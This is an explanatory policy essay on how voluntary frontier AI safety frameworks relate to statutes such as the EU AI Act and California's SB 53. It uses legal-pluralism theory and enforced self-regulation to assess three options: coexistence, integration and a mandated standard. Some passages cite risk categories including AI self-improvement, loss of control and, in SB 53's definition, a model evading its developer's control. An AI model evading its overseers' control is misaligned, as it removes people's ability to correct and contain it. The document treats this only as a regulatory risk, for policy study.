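# Voluntary developer safety frameworks and statutory requirements for frontier AI

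## Developer safety frameworks, frontier AI statutes and three ways to combine them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and which safeguards or limits it applies once a model reaches a given level of capability. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have imposed legal duties covering much of the same conduct, including testing, security and incident reporting. The largest developers therefore work under both their own frameworks and these laws.

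People who work on AI policy disagree about how voluntary developer safety frameworks and statutory requirements should fit together. One proposal would replace the frameworks with a mandated standard, a set of safety requirements written by a legislature or public body that is the same for every covered developer. Another would have statute recognise the frameworks and give them legal force. Governments could also leave the frameworks voluntary, alongside the law. Lawyers faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when newly independent African states had to decide what to do with customary law, and the terms they worked out also apply to AI, though imperfectly.

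### What a safety framework contains

Developers' safety frameworks go by different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a framework should cover: how the developer identifies risks, how it measures them and decides how much risk to accept, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company makes and checks these decisions. An if-then rule connects the measurements to the safeguards. The developer names a measurable sign of danger and sets a threshold for it. If a model crosses the threshold, safeguards of a stated strength have to be in place, and if the developer cannot achieve them, it should pause development or deployment.

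The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the biological and chemical domain, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what was possible with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process for a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans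 a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the reasoning behind the thresholds.

Other frameworks follow the pattern less completely. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted how many of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
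|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

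All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a way to revise their frameworks. Fewer commit to conditions under which they would stop. Only seven commit to testing a model's full capabilities, and a threshold is of little use if the test underestimates them. The companies also differ on which risks they cover. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half include the automation of AI research, but Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination.

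METR's count records only whether an element is present. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company had committed itself to. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding standard for such new documents because those industries have had decades of practice. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion. Much of the shortfall is therefore in commitments that some competitor has already made.

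### From company practice to statute

METR proposed such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, according to METR's *Published company policies*. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their own frameworks. The UK government, which announced the agreement with South Korea, stressed that the signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. It also stressed that, in the extreme case, the signatories had pledged not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

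Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published the frameworks they had promised in front of governments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not, among them Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had issued documents that METR did not count. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

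The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025. It also found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

Four of these laws matter most here, and METR sets out their timetable. The safety duties in the EU's AI Act have applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its requirements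 for a framework and an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028. The three state laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, roughly those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

These legislatures drew on safety frameworks that developers already had. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework of some kind. The state bills that were close to existing industry practice became law. A more demanding California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Six bills are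 a small sample, though, and CSIS describes companies and laws as shaping each other. In its findings for SB 53, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, California's legislature credited the major developers with having voluntarily established frameworks as "an industry best practice". It also found that not every developer's reporting was good enough, and that reporting should become mandatory.

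As the laws take effect, the number of published frameworks is a poor measure of what companies do voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though the institute judged that the documents had "weak teeth". A developer may satisfy a statute with its existing safety framework or with a separate document. It is useful to call whatever it publishes to meet the legal duty a compliance framework, since the text may differ from the one it adopted voluntarily.

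### Legal pluralism

Legal scholars use the term legal pluralism when more than one body of rules governs the same people or conduct and some of the rules do not come from the state. John Griffiths, a leading theorist of the subject, named the opposite view legal centralism and set out to refute it in 1986. His summary of that view, quoted in Gordon Woodman's 1998 review of the field, is that only the state makes law and only the state ought to, with rules "uniform for all persons, exclusive of all other law".

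Griffiths distinguished two kinds of pluralism. In "weak" pluralism, the state recognises other rules and decides how far they count. The standard example is colonial Africa, where European administrations let tribal courts go on applying customary law. Daniel Haile recounts in *Legal Uniformity in Pluralistic Societies* that they allowed this only where the custom did not offend against "natural justice, equity, and good conscience", and the Europeans decided what offended. Griffiths saw this as another form of centralism, because customary law had force only by permission. "Strong" pluralism is the fact that several sets of rules operate in a society, whether or not the state recognises them all.

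Anthropic's 2023 policy was of the strong kind. It governed decisions about training and release before any of the four statutes existed, and it needed no legislature's approval. California's law moved such documents towards the weak kind by requiring large developers to publish a framework and penalising them for breaking it.

Jacques Vanderlinden had earlier drawn a similar distinction, and Woodman's summary of him shows why it matters in practice. Where pluralism exists inside state law, someone can nearly always reconcile the rules, if only through a higher rule that settles which of them prevails. But when one body of rules stands outside state law, the two may contradict each other, and no common rule need exist to resolve the conflict. A developer whose voluntary framework conflicts with its statutory duties may therefore have no such rule to rely on unless the statute provides one.

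Ido Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that Griffiths's distinction assumes a sharp and objective line between the state and society, and treats the state as a single block. The history of AI frameworks supports this objection, because the companies' rules were not purely private even before any statute. Governments convened the Seoul summit at which companies promised to write frameworks, and CSIS thinks the commitments were probably negotiated with the firms in the preceding weeks. The distinction is still useful if weak and strong are treated as the ends of a scale.

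### Allott's three degrees

Griffiths's distinction describes a situation but not what a legislature should do about it. Antony Allott, Professor of African Law at the University of London, provided a more useful scheme for that in his 1968 article *The Unification of Laws in Africa*. Colonial borders had grouped together peoples with quite different laws and divided others with similar laws, and the colonial powers had imposed European law on top of these. The new states inherited this mixture. Many of their leaders wanted one national law, and in 1963 an African conference on the role of customary law resolved that governments should act because gradual change was too slow.

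Allott distinguished three degrees to which a country might bring its laws together. Haile, writing in 1975, quotes his definitions:

- Harmonisation is "the removal of discord, the reconciliation of contradictory elements" between two legal systems. Both continue in force, and each remains self-sufficient.
- Integration combines the separate systems into one new and consistent system. They may live on inside it as sources of rules, but neither can stand alone any more.
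- Unification creates "a new uniform legal system entirely replacing the preexisting legal systems". The old systems cease to exist, both as independent bodies of law and as parts of the new one.

Coexistence leaves safety frameworks voluntary, with their own force inside each company, and removes only the points at which they contradict the law. It is also called harmonisation, but that word causes confusion in the AI debate because "harmonised standards" in EU law are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Integration makes the frameworks part of the legal system. The developer still supplies much of the content, but statute creates the duty to have a framework and the penalty for ignoring it. The current laws are closest to integration. The state laws attach penalties to a document that the company writes, and the EU offers developers a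 code of practice, drafted with industry and others, under which they also write a framework. Unification imposes a mandated standard and leaves the companies' frameworks with no separate force.

Although Allott spoke of degrees, unification differs in kind from coexistence and integration because it ends pluralism, while they manage it. Haile makes the same point about marriage law, where deciding how much of life the nation will regulate uniformly also determines how much pluralism will remain. The content of the old rules can still survive unification. Allott allowed that a unified law might borrow its rules from any of the systems it replaced, so a legislature could copy OpenAI's biological threshold into a statute word for word. The threshold would then bind every developer because the legislature had enacted it, and OpenAI could no longer change it.

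Haile doubted that unification had delivered the benefits its supporters expected: faster economic development, help in building a nation and more certain law. He cited field research from Ethiopia and Tanzania, two countries that had relied heavily on codification, and concluded that uniform laws had done very little for national unity. This evidence concerns the family and nationhood. Only the hope for certainty and fewer conflicts between laws has a close counterpart in AI policy, and the two case studies hardly address it.

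### How far the analogy holds

The comparison with customary law is obviously weak in one respect, because a developer writes the safety framework that binds it and can revise it at will. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Customary law develops within a community and binds people who did not write it. Haile notes that it changes when people move to cities and groups mix, but no one subject to it can rewrite it to suit themselves.

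Much of the case for protecting customary law therefore does not apply to developer frameworks. Haile objected that the reformers imposed a European model of the family on people to whom marriage mattered a great deal. Companies have no similar claim to a legislature's restraint. No community's way of life depends on the Preparedness Framework, and the people an engineered pathogen would kill had no part in writing it. If legislatures should preserve frameworks, they need a practical reason, for instance that developers understand their own models better than regulators do.

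One can also doubt that a framework amounts to a body of rules. The French sociologist Georges Gurvitch would have accepted that it does. In a list that Woodman reproduces, he counted factories, business trusts, trade unions and churches among the independent sources of law. In her 1988 article *Legal Pluralism*, Sally Engle Merry warned that this approach can define law so broadly that it includes every form of social control. The anthropologist Sally Falk Moore offered a usable test, which is whether a social field "can generate rules and coerce or induce compliance to them".

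A developer passes that test with respect to its employees, but its framework may bind the company itself only weakly. Managers can order an engineer to run an evaluation and discipline one who refuses. But the framework's central promises, such as not releasing a model or stopping a training run, are about what the company will do, and nobody inside the company outranks the executives who might break them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to decisions as serious as pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final word. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

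The part of Allott's scheme that does not depend on where rules come from still applies. One can ask of any two bodies of rules whether both continue to exist, whether both remain sources of obligation, and whether each could stand without the other. The answers distinguish the three AI proposals. The last question fits a little loosely, because Allott had in mind legal systems with courts and procedures, and a framework has neither. A voluntary framework can stand alone only in the sense that the developer needs no outside authority to decide what the framework contains.

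The African experience also shows how rules can change once a state recognises them. Colonial governments re-established tribal courts under colonial statutes and enforced only the customs that passed a European test, so what the courts applied could drift away from what people did. Eugen Ehrlich, an early sociologist of law, called the norms that arise from an association's actual practice "living law". An AI developer's living law is the habits of the teams that test and release models. These habits may be stricter or laxer than the compliance framework on the company's website, so a statute that integrates the framework may not affect what the teams do. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scores measure the framework documents and may not reflect practice.

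### Two meanings of "a single standard"

Calls for "a single standard" for AI often conflate whether public rules should replace the frameworks that companies write with whether one government's rules should replace another's. *The Unification of Laws in East Africa* (1963) begins with the same distinction, separating the unification of different types of law within each territory from the unification of the legal systems of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika. A country could do the first without changing its neighbours' laws.

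In the United States the phrase usually concerns the second question. According to CSIS, the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 aim for a light national law that would preempt (that is, displace) existing and future state AI laws. Developers would then answer to one American government on these matters instead of several. Preemption need not affect company frameworks, since Congress could set aside every state's rules and still let each company write its own document. Conversely, California, New York and the EU could each enact a detailed mandatory standard. Company frameworks would then lose their separate force in all three places, and developers would have three public standards to meet.

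An argument about which level of government should regulate frontier AI therefore does little to settle who should write the safety rules. A developer's complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports preemption, while a critic's complaint that company frameworks are vague supports public rules at any level of government. Illinois has already treated the two questions differently. SB 315, as METR notes, makes regulating frontier models an exclusive function of the state, which rules out separate city and county requirements. It also leaves each large developer to write its own framework.

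## The case for one mandated standard

Illinois, California and New York all let large developers decide which test results count as dangerous. Supporters of a mandated standard object, partly because developers make this decision so differently. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), Meta's framework required safeguards only once a model had every capability needed to carry out a threat scenario, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might apply them when a model had only some. Two companies could therefore test similar models, and one could pause deployment while the other released its model.

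Self-written rules also give an advantage to the developer that promises least. A company with strict commitments has to slow down to meet them, while a rival with looser ones can release sooner. Ayobami saw a sign of this pressure in the version of Anthropic's policy then in force. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached or came close to a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. Ayobami thinks competitors should not decide when a company abandons a safeguard, though a company in a commercial race may well want such a clause. A mandated standard would remove the advantage, but only among the developers it covered.

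The state laws let a regulator penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but they also let a developer with a weak framework comply by following it. This is the main complaint of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law in force or proposed at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that the three leading developers had each retreated from or worked around their commitments, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI concludes that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". The claim about existing law is fair for the United States but too broad for Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks.

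### How a mandated standard would work

In its full form, a mandated standard would involve four steps:

1. A public body decides which developers to cover, which risks they must test for, how they must test, and which results place a model at each level of danger.
2. The same body fixes the safeguards that each level requires.
3. Someone independent of the developer, such as a government examiner or an accredited auditor, checks the tests and inspects the safeguards.
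4. The developer may release the model only if the results and the safeguards meet the standard.

The developer's own framework has no legal weight at any of these steps. The company can keep one as an internal manual and may set itself stricter limits, but legally it has to meet only the public standard.

Ayobami sketches a standard the public body might write. It would define each level by tasks that an evaluator can watch a model perform, whereas Meta's framework relies on terms such as "significant uplift", which leave a developer room for interpretation. For risks from autonomous models, a model reaches the third of four levels if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if a research team using it advances the state of the art more than twice as fast as teams without it. The developer must then reduce the real-world risk to medium or hold the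 model back. A model reaches the fourth level if, for example, it can carry out all of AI research and development at a cost competitive with human researchers who use AI tools. A developer that expects to reach that level before its next round of tests, and lacks adequate safeguards, must stop development.

The test about a researcher at Anthropic closely follows Anthropic's own policy, a kind of borrowing that Allott allowed in a unified law. Ayobami also assigns a model to a level if it performs an unlisted task of equal complexity or safety consequence. Without that rule, a developer could avoid a level because the list omitted a task. But the standard is less precise than it looks, because someone has to judge which tasks are equal.

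American bank regulation offers a precedent for moving from company rules to public ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios against which they tested their own stability. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to estimate the effect on their finances. The comparison makes AI testing look slightly more developed than it is, because banks can express their results as a loss of capital, while AI developers have no common unit for the danger of a model.

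### How far the proposals go

The main proposals would all keep developers' frameworks in some form. They differ in how much of the frameworks' content a public body would write and in whether a developer would need permission to release a model.

The idea of licensing is older than the frameworks. In mid-2023, shortly before Anthropic published its policy, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper described increasingly strict options for governments, from encouraging voluntary certification, to making standards compulsory and letting a supervisory authority fine developers that broke them, to requiring a licence for the riskiest models.

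A licence to deploy would resemble the approval of a new drug. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop, because thieves can steal a model, or a company can use it internally, before its release. They compared a development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. They gave company practice a temporary role, in which developers would pilot safety measures, the best measures would become standards, and the standards could eventually become law. If governments made those standards law and also required licences, statutory requirements would almost fully replace voluntary frameworks.

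ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law, keeps more of the existing system. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would still publish its own framework, explaining how it evaluates each risk, at what thresholds it responds and when it notifies the government. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise the standards on a fixed cycle.

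ARI separates two kinds of checking. In compliance assurance, an examiner determines whether a developer follows its own framework, and accredited private auditors might eventually share that work. In adequacy assurance, the government determines whether the framework meets the federal minimum, and it would never delegate this judgement. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they petitioned a court to extend it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

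The blueprint is closer to integration than to unification in Allott's terms, but it would still replace part of the present system because a public body would decide what is adequate. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has a similar structure. Developers would write their own frameworks, which would have to meet minimum requirements, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

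Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give public standards a larger role. Under her plan, published on 7 October 2026 in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets those standards. They would also have to give auditors the access they need and report incidents such as the loss of control over an AI agent, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Cantwell's proposals on standards do not mention the developers' own frameworks.

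The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised two points in its response that determine how much of the companies' frameworks this plan would replace. First, Cantwell's introduction makes the audit a condition of release, but her later section on auditing does not repeat the condition. Second, NIST usually issues voluntary guidance, which Cato prefers, so the standards might not be binding. If the standards are binding and the audit is a condition of release, the plan comes close to full unification. If neither is true, NIST's guidance would coexist with the companies' frameworks. Cantwell's demand for "enforceable" standards supports the stricter reading. Cato fears that outcome and calls it an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

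*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline, comes closest to proposing full replacement of developers' own frameworks. Federal agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy categorises nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control sets biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards matched the risk. A company's own thresholds would then serve little purpose. However, the outline would not require developers to withdraw their existing frameworks or obtain licences for civilian models. It would require independent testing before deployment only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work.

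### Clearance without a published standard

In 2026 the US administration moved towards controlling releases without first writing a public standard. In May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials were considering whether to require government clearance before developers released certain frontier models, according to the National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

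The order President Trump signed in June was milder on paper, asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part.

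Government pressure was stronger than the order suggested. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member calls the result a de facto licensing regime in which nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to qualify.

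The government published nothing to replace company frameworks, so they remained unchanged. But a developer that had met every commitment in its framework could still have its release blocked. Supporters of a mandated standard can cite the episode as a reason to add the missing steps, and ARI offers its blueprint as a replacement for such ad hoc intervention. De Mooy accepts security review before release in principle and suggests export controls as a model. For encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. Similar thresholds for AI would let developers know when a review applied to them.

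### Deciding which results are safe

A mandated standard needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable test results, and there is no settled way to draw it. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that there was no comprehensive set of evaluation methods on which to build a standard, and warned that premature rules could lock in immature practices. The Hyperdimensional essay says that if approval is required without such a line, officials who cannot say what would make a model safe enough will refuse every request to release one.

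Supporters can reply that developers already draw these lines, with the same uncertain science, each time they release a model. A mandated standard changes who draws them and who bears the burden when the evidence is uncertain. Under ARI's blueprint, if anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment stops until the parties resolve the dispute. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a milder rule for inconclusive results. The developer could release the model under close monitoring, with limits on who receives its weights, and the regulator could lift the restrictions after perhaps twelve months without clear evidence of severe risk.

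A legislature could also avoid a fixed line by imposing a general duty of care. In September 2026, US senators were debating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), so the difficulty of drawing a line remained, now in defining "reasonable".

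These replies do not fully answer the objection. A badly chosen threshold affects one company's models when twelve companies set their thresholds separately, but all twelve companies' models when the threshold is part of a mandated standard. This risk is a reason to standardise the list of risks and the reporting of results first, and to set pass marks only where the tests are good enough to support them.

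### Whether the minimum becomes the maximum

A company that spends money on exceeding a legal minimum may gain no legal benefit, while its competitors save the expense. A uniform rule can therefore become a ceiling. Stelling and colleagues found a gap between Anthropic's framework and the median one, which suggests that a standard written around the median would let Anthropic drop many of its commitments and still comply.

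ARI designed its blueprint with this danger in mind. The regulator would use its own judgement instead of averaging industry custom, and could never lower the minimum. If a developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. States could still demand more. Compliance would give developers no immunity or safe harbour against liability under state law, so they would still have a financial reason to do more than the minimum.

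The rising minimum could discourage developers from disclosing expensive safeguards, because a developer that demonstrates one may be bound to it indefinitely. It can also encourage disclosure, since a company that already has the safeguard would benefit if its rivals had to buy one. ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements as safety science improves, provided that the public's margin of safety did not shrink. The regulator would have to measure that margin to apply the condition, and the dispute over safe test results shows how hard that is.

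### What regulators know

Ayobami concedes that developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise would enforce the rules poorly and might come under the industry's influence.

The American government gave little reassurance on this point in mid-2026. According to the Hyperdimensional essay, officials hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, and dismissed him within days. The center's other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos.

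ARI responds that developers should advise on the standards but not write them. Congress would fund permanent teams of government examiners, with special authority over hiring and pay, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Developers would also file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. These reports would narrow the government's knowledge gap only if it could recruit people able to understand them.

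The objection is also weaker for some risks than for others. A developer knows how its model behaves, but government specialists may know more about what it takes to build a weapon. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records a related argument from a Senate hearing, where Cantwell called for the federal government to lead the testing of frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security. The developers' advantage is probably greatest for loss of control over a model, where no agency has comparable experience.

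### Uniform codes and actual practice

A government can replace rules on paper without much changing how people behave. Haile's main finding, that uniform codes did little for national unity, is only indirect evidence of whether people followed them, but some of his details are more relevant. He cites research in which about 80 per cent of the local-law cases in Tanzania depended on customary law. The figure is in a footnote, however, and Haile does not explain whether the judges were applying old local customs or a unified version of them. In Ethiopia, lawmakers meant the civil code to end the uncertainty of customary law, but it appears to have increased it.

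Haile also questioned what Allott considered the strongest argument for unification, that it would spare courts from choosing between conflicting laws. William Twining, a legal scholar who worked in East Africa, was surprised to find local advocates and judges denying that such conflicts caused much practical difficulty. He attributed this partly to local courts generally applying whatever law the judge knew. Similarly, engineers at an AI company who have relied on one set of tests for years may keep using it for their real decisions and produce the official results as paperwork.

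A mandated standard should change practice more easily than a family code did. Few employees are as attached to a capability threshold as people are to their marriage customs. A family code also has to reach a whole population, whereas ARI's blueprint would cover a handful of companies, and examiners could visit all of them. The standard would still depend on the people who apply it daily. If a company can satisfy it by filing a document, its testing teams can carry on as before. That would be harder with an examiner in the building who watches the tests and reads the internal results.

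## The case for making developers' own frameworks legally binding

A legislature can let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds and still penalise a developer that ignores them. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI this way, which is integration in Allott's terms. Scholars of regulation developed the idea long before anyone applied it to AI, and they set conditions for it that the state laws only partly meet.

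### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that governments should require companies to write their own rules and should punish violations of those rules as violations of law. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had interviewed executives at large companies and found that some inspected themselves more thoroughly than governments did. At one drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance.

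Companies are not always willing to use this ability. Braithwaite expected voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost a company money, but he expected managers to ignore advice that was expensive to follow. Under his remedy, which *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) develops further, each company writes rules for its own circumstances. A public agency hears comments from interest groups and then approves the rules or sends them back as too lenient. It cannot approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards. The company also runs an independent inspection group at its own expense. If managers overrule that group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

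Ayres and Braithwaite call this self-regulation "enforced" because the state requires the company to write the rules and can enforce them. Companies have a reason to propose serious rules, since the state will otherwise impose harsher, less suitable ones. Ayres and Braithwaite did not think the model suited most situations, but offered it as one option between trusting companies and commanding them.

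Braithwaite illustrated the benefit with company accounts. Many countries required accounts to be "true and fair", a phrase so loose that a company could nearly always find an eminent accountant to defend its accounts. A single detailed rulebook would have been easier to enforce, but it could not have suited both a backyard business and a multinational bank. Under enforced self-regulation, each company would write its own specific accounting rules and an agency would ratify them. A prosecutor would then only have to show that the company had broken those rules. AI legislators face much the same choice between a vague duty to be reasonable and detailed thresholds that may suit some models badly.

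### When company rules work better than fixed ones

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, place enforced self-regulation within the broader category of management-based regulation, which requires firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Other kinds of regulation tell firms which equipment or methods to use, or set a result that they must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management-based regulation strongest when the government cannot cheaply measure the results it cares about and either the firms differ from one another or their technology keeps changing.

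Catastrophic harm from AI is hard to measure in advance. An agency can monitor a factory's emissions and set a limit, but it cannot wait for engineered epidemics to happen so that it can count them. Coglianese and Lazer's closest example is the chemical industry, where serious accidents are rare and no simple laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. A good proxy would remove the difficulty. For instance, regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring the gas. Tests of a model's capabilities are the obvious proxy in AI, but they do not yet predict harm nearly as reliably as fuel use predicts emissions. As the tests improve, the case for leaving thresholds to developers will weaken, probably sooner for some risks than for others.

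The condition about differences between firms fits frontier AI less well. The American rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical plants to public wastewater works. The state AI laws place their heaviest duties on a handful of companies, which build broadly similar models. These companies meet the condition mainly because their technology changes quickly. Rapid change is a good reason to revise the rules often, but a public agency could make those revisions.

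The small number of developers also strengthens the case for government approval of their frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer observe that Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American regulator, which had fewer resources for the firms it oversaw, checked plans only afterwards. Reviewing a few AI frameworks each year would take far less work than reviewing thousands of factory plans, although each review would need rare expertise.

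### What the state has to enforce

Even where both conditions hold, a company may plan carelessly or fail to carry out a good plan. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out what the state must enforce. In it, C is the cost of planning and M is the company's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the company loses money. The company does not know M until it has planned, so it begins with an expected value, E(M).

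If a company expects to gain more from acting on a plan than the planning costs, and acting does turn out to be profitable, it will plan and act without any law. If planning does not look worthwhile but acting would be profitable, the state need only require planning. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals, requiring firms to plan reductions but not to follow their plans. If the company plans willingly and then finds that acting would lose money, the state has to enforce the plan. If both planning and acting would lose money, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common situation, the state has to enforce both.

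Several AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any statute required them, so they evidently thought some planning was worthwhile. Carrying out a framework is more likely to leave a company worse off when it would delay a valuable model while competitors release theirs. The company will carry out the framework only if its loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for abandoning it, which depends on the size of the fine and the chance of detection.

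Enforcing plans also changes what companies are willing to plan. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million through planning. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a safety measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning. An AI developer under a binding framework has a similar reason to promise less, or to search less hard for dangers that would trigger its promises. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a state that enforces plans must at least make the planning visible.

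### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers two groups of developers, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted law. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones need a framework.

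The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
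- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

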